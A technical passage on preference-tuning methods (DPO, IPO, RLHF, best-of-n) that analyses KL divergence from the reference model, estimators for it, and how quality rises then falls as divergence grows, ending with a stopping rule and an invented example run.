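The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.096 nats at β = 1 and 0.64 nats at β = 0.1. The labels in this dataset are fairly mild, with A beating B in 60% of their pairs, B beating C in 75% and A beating C in 82%. But setting β = 0.1 raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so the optimal policy writes A 99% of the time. The divergence can't go much higher than 0.64 here, because the reference model already writes A half the time, and a policy that always writes A has a divergence of only log 2 = 0.693 nats.

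The log-ratios of whole responses have no such low limit, because they are sums over tokens and small differences add up. If the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response is on average 0.1 nats higher under π_w than under π_l, the log-ratio of the response is 20. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the response's reference probability by e^200 before rescaling.

When the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the optimum is exactly π_w. Pan and colleagues note this when arguing that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. But with a smaller β, the optimum is much further from the reference model than π_w is. In the example, when the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.91, although A makes up only 60% of the chosen responses.

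The overshoot disappears if the rejected responses always come from the current policy. Replacing π_l with π in the formula and solving again gives π ∝ π_ref^(β/(1+β)) · π_w^(1/(1+β)), a compromise between the reference model and the chosen distribution. At β = 0.1, this gives A a probability of 0.59. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, the gradient in this setting is close to that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a weak KL penalty. When they trained models both ways, the benchmark scores were nearly the same.

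### Pairs that are not independent

Pairs from a strong and a weak model come closest to the theorem's assumption that the two responses are drawn independently, since each model generates its response without access to the other's. Pairs made by revision depart from it most, because each chosen response is an edited copy of the rejected one. Selecting by score also breaks the assumption. The best of five samples always outscores the worst, whereas with independent draws the chosen response would sometimes score lower. Pan and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt with a reward model and paired them by rank, so their theorem does not strictly describe their own experiments.

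Because of this error, the theorem's formula can give a finite move where the loss sets no limit. Suppose a model writes only two responses, A and B, equally often. A builder draws two samples per prompt, and a reward model always prefers A to B. Pairs of identical responses carry no information, but if they are counted, A makes up three quarters of the chosen responses and one quarter of the rejected ones. At β = 1, the formula therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by 9. But B never beats A in this dataset, so the loss keeps falling however far the odds rise. If the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws with the same frequencies, B would beat A in one in ten informative pairs, and those pairs would keep the odds from rising past 9.

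The theorem also fails where the rejected distribution gives zero probability to a response that the chosen distribution can produce, because the ratio there is infinite. Like the derivation of DPO, it assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response.

### The price of rare behaviour

A lower limit on the divergence holds for any policy, however it came about. Let S be a set of responses, such as all those that contain a bulleted list. Say that the reference model produces a response in S with probability q and the policy does so with probability p. The divergence then splits into three parts: one for the change in how often S occurs, one for changes within S and one for changes outside it. The last two are never negative, so

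KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The two sides are equal when the policy only changes how often S occurs and keeps the relative probabilities within S and outside it as they were. Raising the probability of S to 0.9 has these minimum costs:

| Probability under the reference model | Minimum KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 |
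| 0.000001 | 12.1 |

Once the behaviour is rare, making it ten times rarer adds about 2.1 nats to the KL divergence needed to teach it. This holds whether or not the behaviour is good, so teaching a model a correct answer that it would give once in a million attempts takes as much KL divergence as teaching it an equally rare piece of nonsense. In RLHF at β = 0.1, either one would have to bring at least 1.21 of extra reward to offset the KL penalty.

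Even a low divergence allows large changes in behaviour. One nat is enough to raise a behaviour from one in a million responses to about 9.5%. The usual figure is also an average over prompts, so a policy that diverges by 12.1 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others has an average divergence of only 0.12 nats.

### Best-of-n sampling for comparison

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training of the policy, but it does change the distribution of the output, and the divergence is easy to calculate. Give each response a rank u, the share of the reference model's output that scores lower. An ordinary sample has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has the density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

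KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if ties never happen. Responses are discrete, so ties can happen, and in practice the formula gives an upper limit. This limit is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

If S is the top-scoring tenth of responses, the best of 22 samples falls in S nine times out of ten, with a KL divergence of at most 2.14 nats. The minimum for that success rate is 1.76 nats, so best-of-n is fairly efficient. If S is the top-scoring millionth, the same success rate takes 2.3 million samples and up to 13.7 nats. By the same formula, the 44.9 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO on the smaller Pythia model would correspond to the best of nearly 10^20 samples. The summaries were nowhere near that good, which is another sign that much of the movement was wasted.

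DPO on best-of-n data does not reproduce best-of-n sampling. Suppose each chosen response is the best of five and each rejected one is the worst of a separate five, so that the two are independent. The chosen responses are at most 0.81 nats from the reference model. But the ratio π_w/π_l is [u/(1 − u)]⁴, where u is a response's percentile rank under the reward model, written as a fraction. This ratio is 1 at the median and 6,561 at the 90th percentile. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the tenth power of the ratio, up to a normalising constant, and at the 90th percentile that power is about 10^38. The policy therefore gives practically all its probability to the top of the reward model's ranking, where the reward model's errors do most harm.

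### When one response always wins

The derivation above set the margin so that σ(margin) matched the share of labels in favour of one response. A share of 80% gives a margin of 1.39, 95% gives 2.94 and 99.9% gives 6.91. If the share is 100%, no finite margin matches it, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The change in log-ratio is the margin divided by β, so it also grows without limit at every β, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and concludes that the KL penalty gets weaker the closer the preferences are to deterministic.

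The preferences may be much less one-sided than the labels. If 80% of annotators would prefer response a, three annotators will all pick it about half the time, while a single label is always unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the common practice of recording just two responses per prompt, which might wrongly suggest that the winner would always win. On that reading, nearly every DPO dataset is deterministic. The problem is somewhat milder in a neural network because similar pairs act on the same parameters. If annotators prefer the shorter answer in some pairs and the longer one in others, the effects of those labels partly cancel.

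When a deterministic reward model supplies the labels, more labels for the same pair don't help, because they all agree. The labels also don't record the size of the gap between scores. In the bread example, A scored 9, B scored 7 and E scored 3, but A beats B with the same certainty as it beats E. RLHF with the same reward model would use the scores. At β = 1, its optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by a finite factor, e² ≈ 7.4.

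Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues offer a related explanation of why RLHF may resist this kind of overfitting better than DPO. When all labels are 0 or 1, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but a real reward model, usually regularised, underfits the labels and so gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

An infinite margin need not mean an infinite reverse KL. If the labels put all the responses to a prompt in a strict order, the optimal policy always writes the first one, and its divergence is −log π_ref of that response. In the three-response example this is 0.693 nats. For a response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference model, it is 139 nats. (The forward KL is infinite in both cases, because the policy has given up responses that the reference model still writes.)

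Real training stops long before it reaches such a policy, and β still influences where it stops. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to 1% after the log-ratio changes by 4.6 at β = 1, but only after it changes by 46 at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore slows the drift, although it no longer determines the end point. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. With deterministic labels, the constraint doesn't limit drift at the optimum either, so the remaining limits are the learning rate, the number of steps and the network's rigidity.

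### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), to restore the effect of β. They start from a general objective,

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that supplied the dataset's responses, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. (They write τ for β.) If Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum is the one that RLHF and DPO share. This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 earns 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so that the first improvement earns 0.009 and the second earns 0.4.

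To learn from recorded pairs, define h as the margin divided by β:

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The original loss takes the two responses in random order and sets a target for their log-ratio of 1/β if the first one won and 0 if it lost. Averaging over the two orders gives ½(h − 1/β)² + ½h², which equals (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. The loss on a dataset is therefore

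L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²].

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss in terms of the margin, with a target of ½. Raheja and Pochhi give a target of 1, which requires twice the change in log-ratio for the same β, so it helps to check which version a piece of code uses.

When β = 0.1, the usual target is h = 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148. The gradient is zero when a pair reaches its target, and if the pair overshoots, the gradient reverses and lowers h. For a pair that always carries the same label, the DPO gradient never reaches zero or reverses.

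The three-response example shows the effect. We keep the same reference model and assume that A always beats B and C, B always beats C, and the three comparisons are equally common. The optimal policies then have the following divergences.

| Labels and loss | KL at β = 1 | KL at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, DPO | 0.096 | 0.64 |
| Strict order, DPO | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Strict order, IPO | 0.030 | 0.60 |

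With IPO, β matters again. The three comparisons cannot all reach the loss's target at once, because the change for A against C must equal the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the change is two thirds of the target for each pair of neighbouring responses and four thirds for A against C. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* notes that minimising this kind of loss is ordinary linear regression when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, up to the normalising term. The solution is proportional to 1/β, so doubling β halves the changes.

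IPO shares some of DPO's problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. The proof that IPO has a single optimum also assumes that the dataset's responses come from a distribution covering everything the reference model can write. No finite set of long responses covers all of that, so divergence needs to be measured in IPO runs as well as DPO runs.

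IPO also gives every pair the same target margin, whether the chosen response is much better or barely better. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) uses graded preferences, so the margin varies from pair to pair. The original evidence that IPO avoids overfitting comes from small artificial choice problems, not from language models.

### The limit set by the reward gain

At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the divergence is at most the reward gain divided by β. The 2R/β limit given earlier is a special case of this bound. Yamamoto and Kawahara rely on it to argue that preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge in place.

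We can also say exactly how loose the bound is. By the identity used earlier to derive the optimal policy, the optimum beats the reference model by β times the forward KL. Adding this to the penalty gives

(reward gain)/β = KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π).

The bound is therefore too high by exactly the forward KL, which is large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model writes often. In the example with independent draws, the reward is s. At β = 1 the gain is 0.224, so the bound is 0.224 nats, while the true divergence is 0.096. At β = 0.1 the gain rises to 0.418 and the bound to 4.18 nats, while the true divergence is 0.64. Most of the difference comes from response C, which the policy almost never produces.

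For IPO, the gain is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 and the divergence of the optimum can't exceed 1/β. For DPO with deterministic labels, the implied rewards are infinite, so the bound sets no limit. The bound also doesn't apply to a policy that isn't at the optimum after training. Yamamoto and Kawahara recognise this last problem and regard training far past the optimum as the real danger to stored knowledge.

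### The sharpness of the data

Two datasets can require similar amounts of movement and still change a model in different ways. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information Distribution*, describe the change itself as a probability distribution over responses:

q(y) = [π(y)/π_ref(y)] / Σ_y′ [π(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

Pan and colleagues derive the differential information distribution, q, through Bayes's rule. They consider a property of responses, such as being safe, that depends only on the text and not on the model that wrote it. Learning that a response has this property turns the reference model's distribution into the policy's. q is the distribution of responses with the property when all responses start out equally likely. For the optimum in their theorem, q is (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to 1. In the three-response example, q is (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) at β = 1 and about (0.98,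 0.02, 0) at β = 0.1.

Won and colleagues also run the calculation in the other direction. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the builder has a target policy π* in mind, the rejected responses should come from

π_l ∝ π_ref · (π_ref/π*)^β.

Suppose the target is the β = 1 optimum in the first table, 0.096 nats from the reference model, and training uses β = 0.1. The rejected responses should then have probabilities of 0.479, 0.299 and 0.222, close to the reference model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A slight contrast is therefore enough at a small β if the labels are statistical in this way. The formula is circular as a recipe, as the researchers acknowledge, because it requires sampling using the policy that training is supposed to produce.

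The first version of *Differential Information* (2025) tests whether real preference data describes a change to the reference model or describes the target policy directly. It compares ordinary DPO with a variant that removes π_ref from the implicit reward. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, a synthetic dataset, a separate reward model scored ordinary DPO's outputs higher than the variant's. This favours the first reading, which implies that the same dataset leads different starting models to different final policies.

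Entropy, −Σ q log q, measures how sharp q is, and is low when a few responses hold most of the probability. Won and colleagues claim that q has lower entropy than the reference model when the policy concentrates on the reference model's most probable responses, and higher entropy when the policy spreads its probability more widely. They expect sharp data from a single criterion such as factual correctness, and diffuse data from general instruction-following, where many styles and aims count at once. Diffuse data would then lower the probability of the reference model's most likely responses, including many of the chosen ones, which is how they explain likelihood displacement.

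They call the argument qualitative, and it needs care. If the policy has not moved, q is flat and has the highest possible entropy. The claim excludes this case by assuming that q is close to zero for text the reference model would almost never write. Where q is concentrated also matters. If the reference model's probabilities are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and q is (0.04, 0.93, 0.03), q is sharper than the reference model, but the resulting policy is (0.43, 0.55, 0.02), which is much more spread out than the reference model.

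The measurements partly support the claim. The estimated entropy of the preference information in UltraFeedback was between 464 and 696 nats, depending on β, compared with a little under 375 for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro it was between 694 and 882, compared with 418. On both datasets, chosen responses became less likely during DPO. The researchers also built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. It did better than ordinary DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks but generally worse on open-ended instructions.

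The entropy estimates are unreliable, however. One DPO run on Magpie-Pro had a lower estimated entropy than the variant that should have been sharper, and it also had the best score on one instruction-following test. The researchers mark that entropy estimate as a possible outlier from an unstable measurement. Entropy over whole responses also tends to grow with their length, so longer outputs could account for some of the differences.

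## Measuring the divergence and judging when it is too large

Real training stops short of the optimal policy, so we can't use the formulas for that policy to calculate how far a particular run has moved from the reference model. We have to measure it by sampling from the trained model.

### Sampling and scoring

Computing KL(π‖π_ref) exactly would require a sum over every possible text, but it can be estimated from samples. The current policy writes one or more responses to each of a few hundred prompts not used in training. The estimate is the average, over all responses, of the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

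The responses must come from the same distribution that the scoring uses. Sampling at a temperature below 1, or from only the most probable tokens, produces text from a narrower distribution than π, so the average log-ratio is no longer the KL divergence. In their 2024 study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to 256 held-out prompts at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 512 tokens.

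The measurement is worth running once before training, when the two models are identical and every log-ratio should be zero. Small non-zero values usually mean that the programs that generate and score the text compute slightly different probabilities.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that responses from a slightly older checkpoint, π_old, can be used to estimate the KL divergence if each log-ratio is weighted by π(y|x)/π_old(y|x). This saves generation time, but it works only when the two checkpoints are close together. Otherwise a few responses receive nearly all the weight.

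### Three estimators on a small example

Write ℓ for the log-ratio of one sampled response, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Averaging ℓ itself is the obvious estimator, but ℓ is negative for many responses while the KL divergence never is, so positive and negative values cancel and the average can be noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares it with two alternatives. Training code often calls the three k1, k2 and k3:

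- plain log-ratio (k1): ℓ
- squared (k2): ½ℓ²
- always-positive (k3): ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

The average of the squared form differs from the KL divergence, but only slightly when the policy is close to the reference model. The always-positive form adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio. This term averages zero over the policy's responses, so it introduces no bias, and it tends to be high when the log-ratio is low, which cancels some of the noise.

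In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One policy gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The other, which has moved almost all its probability to B, a response that nobody judged, gives them 0.003, 0.993 and 0.004. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each estimator for a single sampled response.

| Estimator | Near policy (true KL 0.347) | Far policy (true KL 1.160) |
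|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 0.347 ± 0.89 | 1.160 ± 0.45 |
| Squared | 0.456 ± 0.42 | 0.774 ± 0.78 |
| Always-positive | 0.347 ± 0.26 | 1.160 ± 10.6 |

For the near policy, the always-positive form is clearly the best. For the far policy, it is more than 20 times as noisy as the plain log-ratio because of response A. The reference model produces A 60% of the time and the policy produces it 0.3% of the time, so the ratio π_ref/π is 200 and a single A adds 194 to the batch total. The estimator is therefore wrong in nearly every batch of 100 responses, although it is right on average. About half of these batches contain neither A nor C and give an estimate of 0.50, less than half the true value, while a batch with one A and no C gives 2.4.

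Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of the plain log-ratio was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for the always-positive form. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7, and the bias of the squared form had grown from 0.2% to 25%. If we extend the calculation to 5 nats, the plain log-ratio has the lower standard deviation, at 0.63 times the true value compared with 30 times for the always-positive form, and the squared form averages 17.5 nats. DPO often takes models to tens of nats, well above the divergences at which the always-positive form performed better in Schulman's test.

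Amini and colleagues found the same thing in a language model. They used DPO to train a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts taken from the first few tokens of reviews. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain log-ratio and 2.54 for the always-positive form, which averaged 6.28 despite being unbiased in theory. They attribute this to numerical instability in the ratio π_ref/π. Rare responses missing from the samples would also have lowered the average. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the original model would often have written a negative review and the trained model almost never does.

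One proposed estimator improves on the plain log-ratio by computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adding up these values. Each value still depends on the randomly sampled text before that position, but not on which token is sampled next. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and in theory it is never noisier than the plain log-ratio. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, which the plain log-ratio would need about twice as many responses to match. The models already compute these distributions, so the estimator mainly needs extra memory to store a whole distribution at every token.

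The standard deviation of 0.16 reflects only the randomness in sampling responses, since the prompts stayed the same. A different set of 512 prompts would add further variation, so it is better to use one fixed set for every checkpoint.

### Estimators inside a training loss

RLHF, and variants of DPO with an added KL penalty, also need the gradient of the divergence. An estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient if the code differentiates it on a fixed batch, because this ignores how changing the parameters changes which responses the policy generates.

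*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting it directly into the loss adds noise but no KL penalty on average, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The always-positive form gives a biased gradient in both the reward and the loss. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, uses this form in the loss, where its average gradient is that of the forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL.

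The squared form, ½ℓ², is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is ℓ∇log π, whose average over the policy's responses is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). The best estimator for plotting the divergence can therefore be the worst one to use as a loss. Measuring the divergence separately, outside the training code, would reveal a penalty that has no effect.

Noise in the gradient matters too. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models by RLHF with the plain estimator and 18 with their own, with β ranging from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with their estimator made up 76% of those with the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

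### Values per token and per response

A chart labelled "KL" may show log-ratios summed over each response's tokens or averaged per token, and the per-token average can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose the policy generates a 50-token response with a log-ratio of 10 and a 450-token response with a log-ratio of 20. The mean per response is 15 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.06 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.12.

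The RLHF objective and all the formulas so far use the KL divergence per response, which depends heavily on length. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 50-token summary and 50 nats over a 500-token answer, so a limit that worked for summaries is a poor guide for long answers. If a policy learns to write longer text, its divergence per response can rise while its divergence per token stays level or falls. A cap on length lowers the divergence per response because it excludes the tokens the model would have written after the cap.

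The always-positive form is also safer when applied token by token. Amini and colleagues applied it to the probability ratio of a whole response, which is a product of many token ratios and can become very large. Applying it to each token and adding the results is also unbiased, and the individual ratios are much less extreme. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has a function for this, and according to its documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution being measured. Tokens from any other source still give a non-negative number, but it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

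### Log-ratios on the training pairs

DPO software reports the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses at every step. Divided by β, these are average log-ratios, and they cost nothing extra, so it is tempting to read them as the divergence. But they are averages over responses in the dataset. For responses from any distribution μ,

E_{y∼μ}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π).

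If μ is the current policy, the last term is zero and the average is the reverse KL. If μ is the reference model, the other term is zero and the average is the negative of the forward KL. In the three-response example with the near policy, the average is +0.347 on the policy's responses and −0.277 on the reference model's.

For any other source, the average only compares the policy's distance from μ with the reference model's. It is positive if the policy is closer and negative if it is farther away. An average of zero could mean that the policy hasn't moved at all or that it has moved a long way in some other direction.

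Many DPO recipes first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. The chosen distribution then roughly matches π_ref, so the average chosen log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), as Rafailov and colleagues explain. It starts near zero and falls as the policy moves away from π_ref in any direction. A falling chosen likelihood here mainly reflects this movement and doesn't by itself show that the model has got worse. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against this estimate of forward KL on held-out data, quality first rose and then fell, so some loss of likelihood accompanied improvement.

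The approximation requires a reference model that closely resembles the source of the chosen responses. It fails for an off-the-shelf model trained on UltraFeedback's responses, which other models wrote. It is more reasonable when the chosen response is the best of five samples from the reference model, because the distribution of such responses is at most 0.81 nats from π_ref. An average chosen log-ratio of −30 would then put the policy between 30 and 31 nats from the chosen distribution in forward KL. The reverse KL could be much smaller or larger.

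The mismatch between data and policy also explains why DPO's own restraint weakens during training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around the starting point. With h for the margin divided by β, as before, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2)·E[h] + (β²/8)·E[h²].

The term in h drives the two responses apart, and the squared term counteracts this. If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to that of KL(π‖π_ref), so it acts as a real KL penalty. With a fixed dataset of the reference model's responses, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of a choice among four responses, the squared term and the true KL penalty push in nearly the same direction when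 regularisation is strong. As β gets smaller and the policy moves further from the reference model, their directions separate quickly and can even become opposed.

### True reward against divergence in RLHF

We can't judge whether a measured divergence of 20 nats is too large without knowing how quality changes as divergence grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard picture of this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which was not used in that optimisation.

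The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the score that training was maximising kept on rising. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, and R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β here is not the KL coefficient.) The square root is natural because, close to the reference model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

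For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. It falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. For best-of-n, it falls to zero at 4 times the divergence at the peak. Stopping somewhat late therefore loses some quality, and stopping very late leaves a model worse than the one it started from.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

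"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also reached a higher KL before it overoptimised. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without improving it, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. The curves were regular within each method, but a lower KL doesn't mean a less overoptimised model when the methods differ.

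The gold model stands in for human judgement, and this design doesn't test how well the two agree. Annotators who prefer answers that merely look right would add a further source of overoptimisation, which the design can't detect.

### The same curve in DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same decline would appear. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − margin), so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and tried seven values of β for each loss. After SFT on the task, they trained each model for one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset, and they measured quality by the win rate, the share of comparisons the model's summary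 won.

With all three losses, win rates rose as the divergence grew, up to a point, and then fell. In the runs with small β, which permit the most divergence, quality was highest after about 25% of the epoch and then fell while KL continued to rise. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so quality peaked soon after warmup ended. The win rates come from only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks could be somewhat earlier or later.

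The 1B model drifted furthest and overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was the most resistant. Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same kind of task, where DPO moved their 2.8B model further than their 1.4B one. The effect of size on drift is unsettled because the studies used different training settings and each tested only a few models.

IPO drifted least at a given β, and at 6.9B it showed little or no overoptimisation. This fits IPO's finite target margin, which was 1 in these experiments. SLiC also stops widening the margin at 1, yet it behaved much like DPO, possibly because IPO penalises margins above the target and SLiC doesn't. The experiments did not test this, and β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the three losses.

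The usual training metrics did not show when win rate had peaked. For DPO and SLiC, win rate had almost no relation to implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward. For IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures; it disappeared among models of the same size. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was often well past the peak in win rate.

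Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than its exact equation. The researchers saw similar trends when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9B, and the quarter-epoch figure comes from one summarisation dataset, so it is a reason to evaluate early but a poor default run length for larger models.

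These curves also don't prove that divergence causes the decline, because divergence and training time rise together. Song and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, a penalty on fresh samples both reduced the divergence and improved the summaries.

### How the budget depends on the number of comparisons

More preference data should support a larger divergence from the reference model, because the reward model or the policy has learned to distinguish more responses. Gao and colleagues saw this trend but found no clean formula for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one, in which the largest possible gain in true reward with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows like √min(log M, K).

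Their model treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply. A policy that diverges by K nats from a reference model with no knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing in the data helps to recognise a good response outside that set. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared ones are candidates, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The full bound is

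gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), extra divergence cannot raise the bound, and it is likely to do harm if the reward model is imperfect. The limit on K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, rising by about 0.7 nats when the number of comparisons doubles and 2.3 nats when it grows tenfold. For 92,000 comparisons, the limit is 12.1 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt and 7.5 nats if one in a hundred is. DPO runs on summaries have reached divergences several times larger. But the formula assumes that no divergence is wasted, so the growth rate is more useful than the absolute number.

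To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the larger model. They used 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 128 test prompts. They either selected among these responses by best-of-n or reweighted them to approximate the RLHF optimum, and recorded the highest true reward reached across all strengths of optimisation.

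For the 0.6B reward model with noiseless labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but both mean that returns to data diminish quickly. For the 1.7B and 4B reward models, also trained on noiseless labels, √log M fitted better than log M. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, although log M then fitted very slightly better for the smallest model.

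The experiments support the theory's claims about peak reward more directly than the advice about divergence budgets, because the researchers fitted the height of the peak against M but not the divergence at which the peak occurred. They also trained no policies, by reinforcement learning or DPO, and used no human preferences. For a DPO run, it is reasonable to conclude that doubling the dataset does not justify doubling the permitted divergence.

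Collecting fresh labels on the new policy's own responses can also extend the budget. Gao and colleagues consider training in k rounds, each with a new reward model. If the constants a and b stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the gain at d rises by b·d·log k. The peak would then move to k times its original distance. This cannot hold as k keeps growing, and the researchers expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

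### A stopping rule and what to log

The divergence at which quality peaks depends on the method, the length of the responses, the data and probably the model, so these results don't give a universal limit in nats. The shape of the curve does carry over, and a stopping rule can use it by tracking quality and divergence together.

To judge when the divergence is too large, a practitioner can save a checkpoint after every tenth of the first epoch and sample responses from each one to the same held-out prompts. At each checkpoint, they measure the divergence and have a judge compare the responses with the reference model's. They stop training when the win rate has dropped below its best value by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Then, among the checkpoints whose win rate is within one standard error of the best, they keep the one with the lowest divergence.

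Here is an invented run with 1,000 prompts:

| Share of epoch | DPO loss | KL per response, in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 6 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.61 | 14 | 58% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 23 | 59% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 31 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 39 | 54% |

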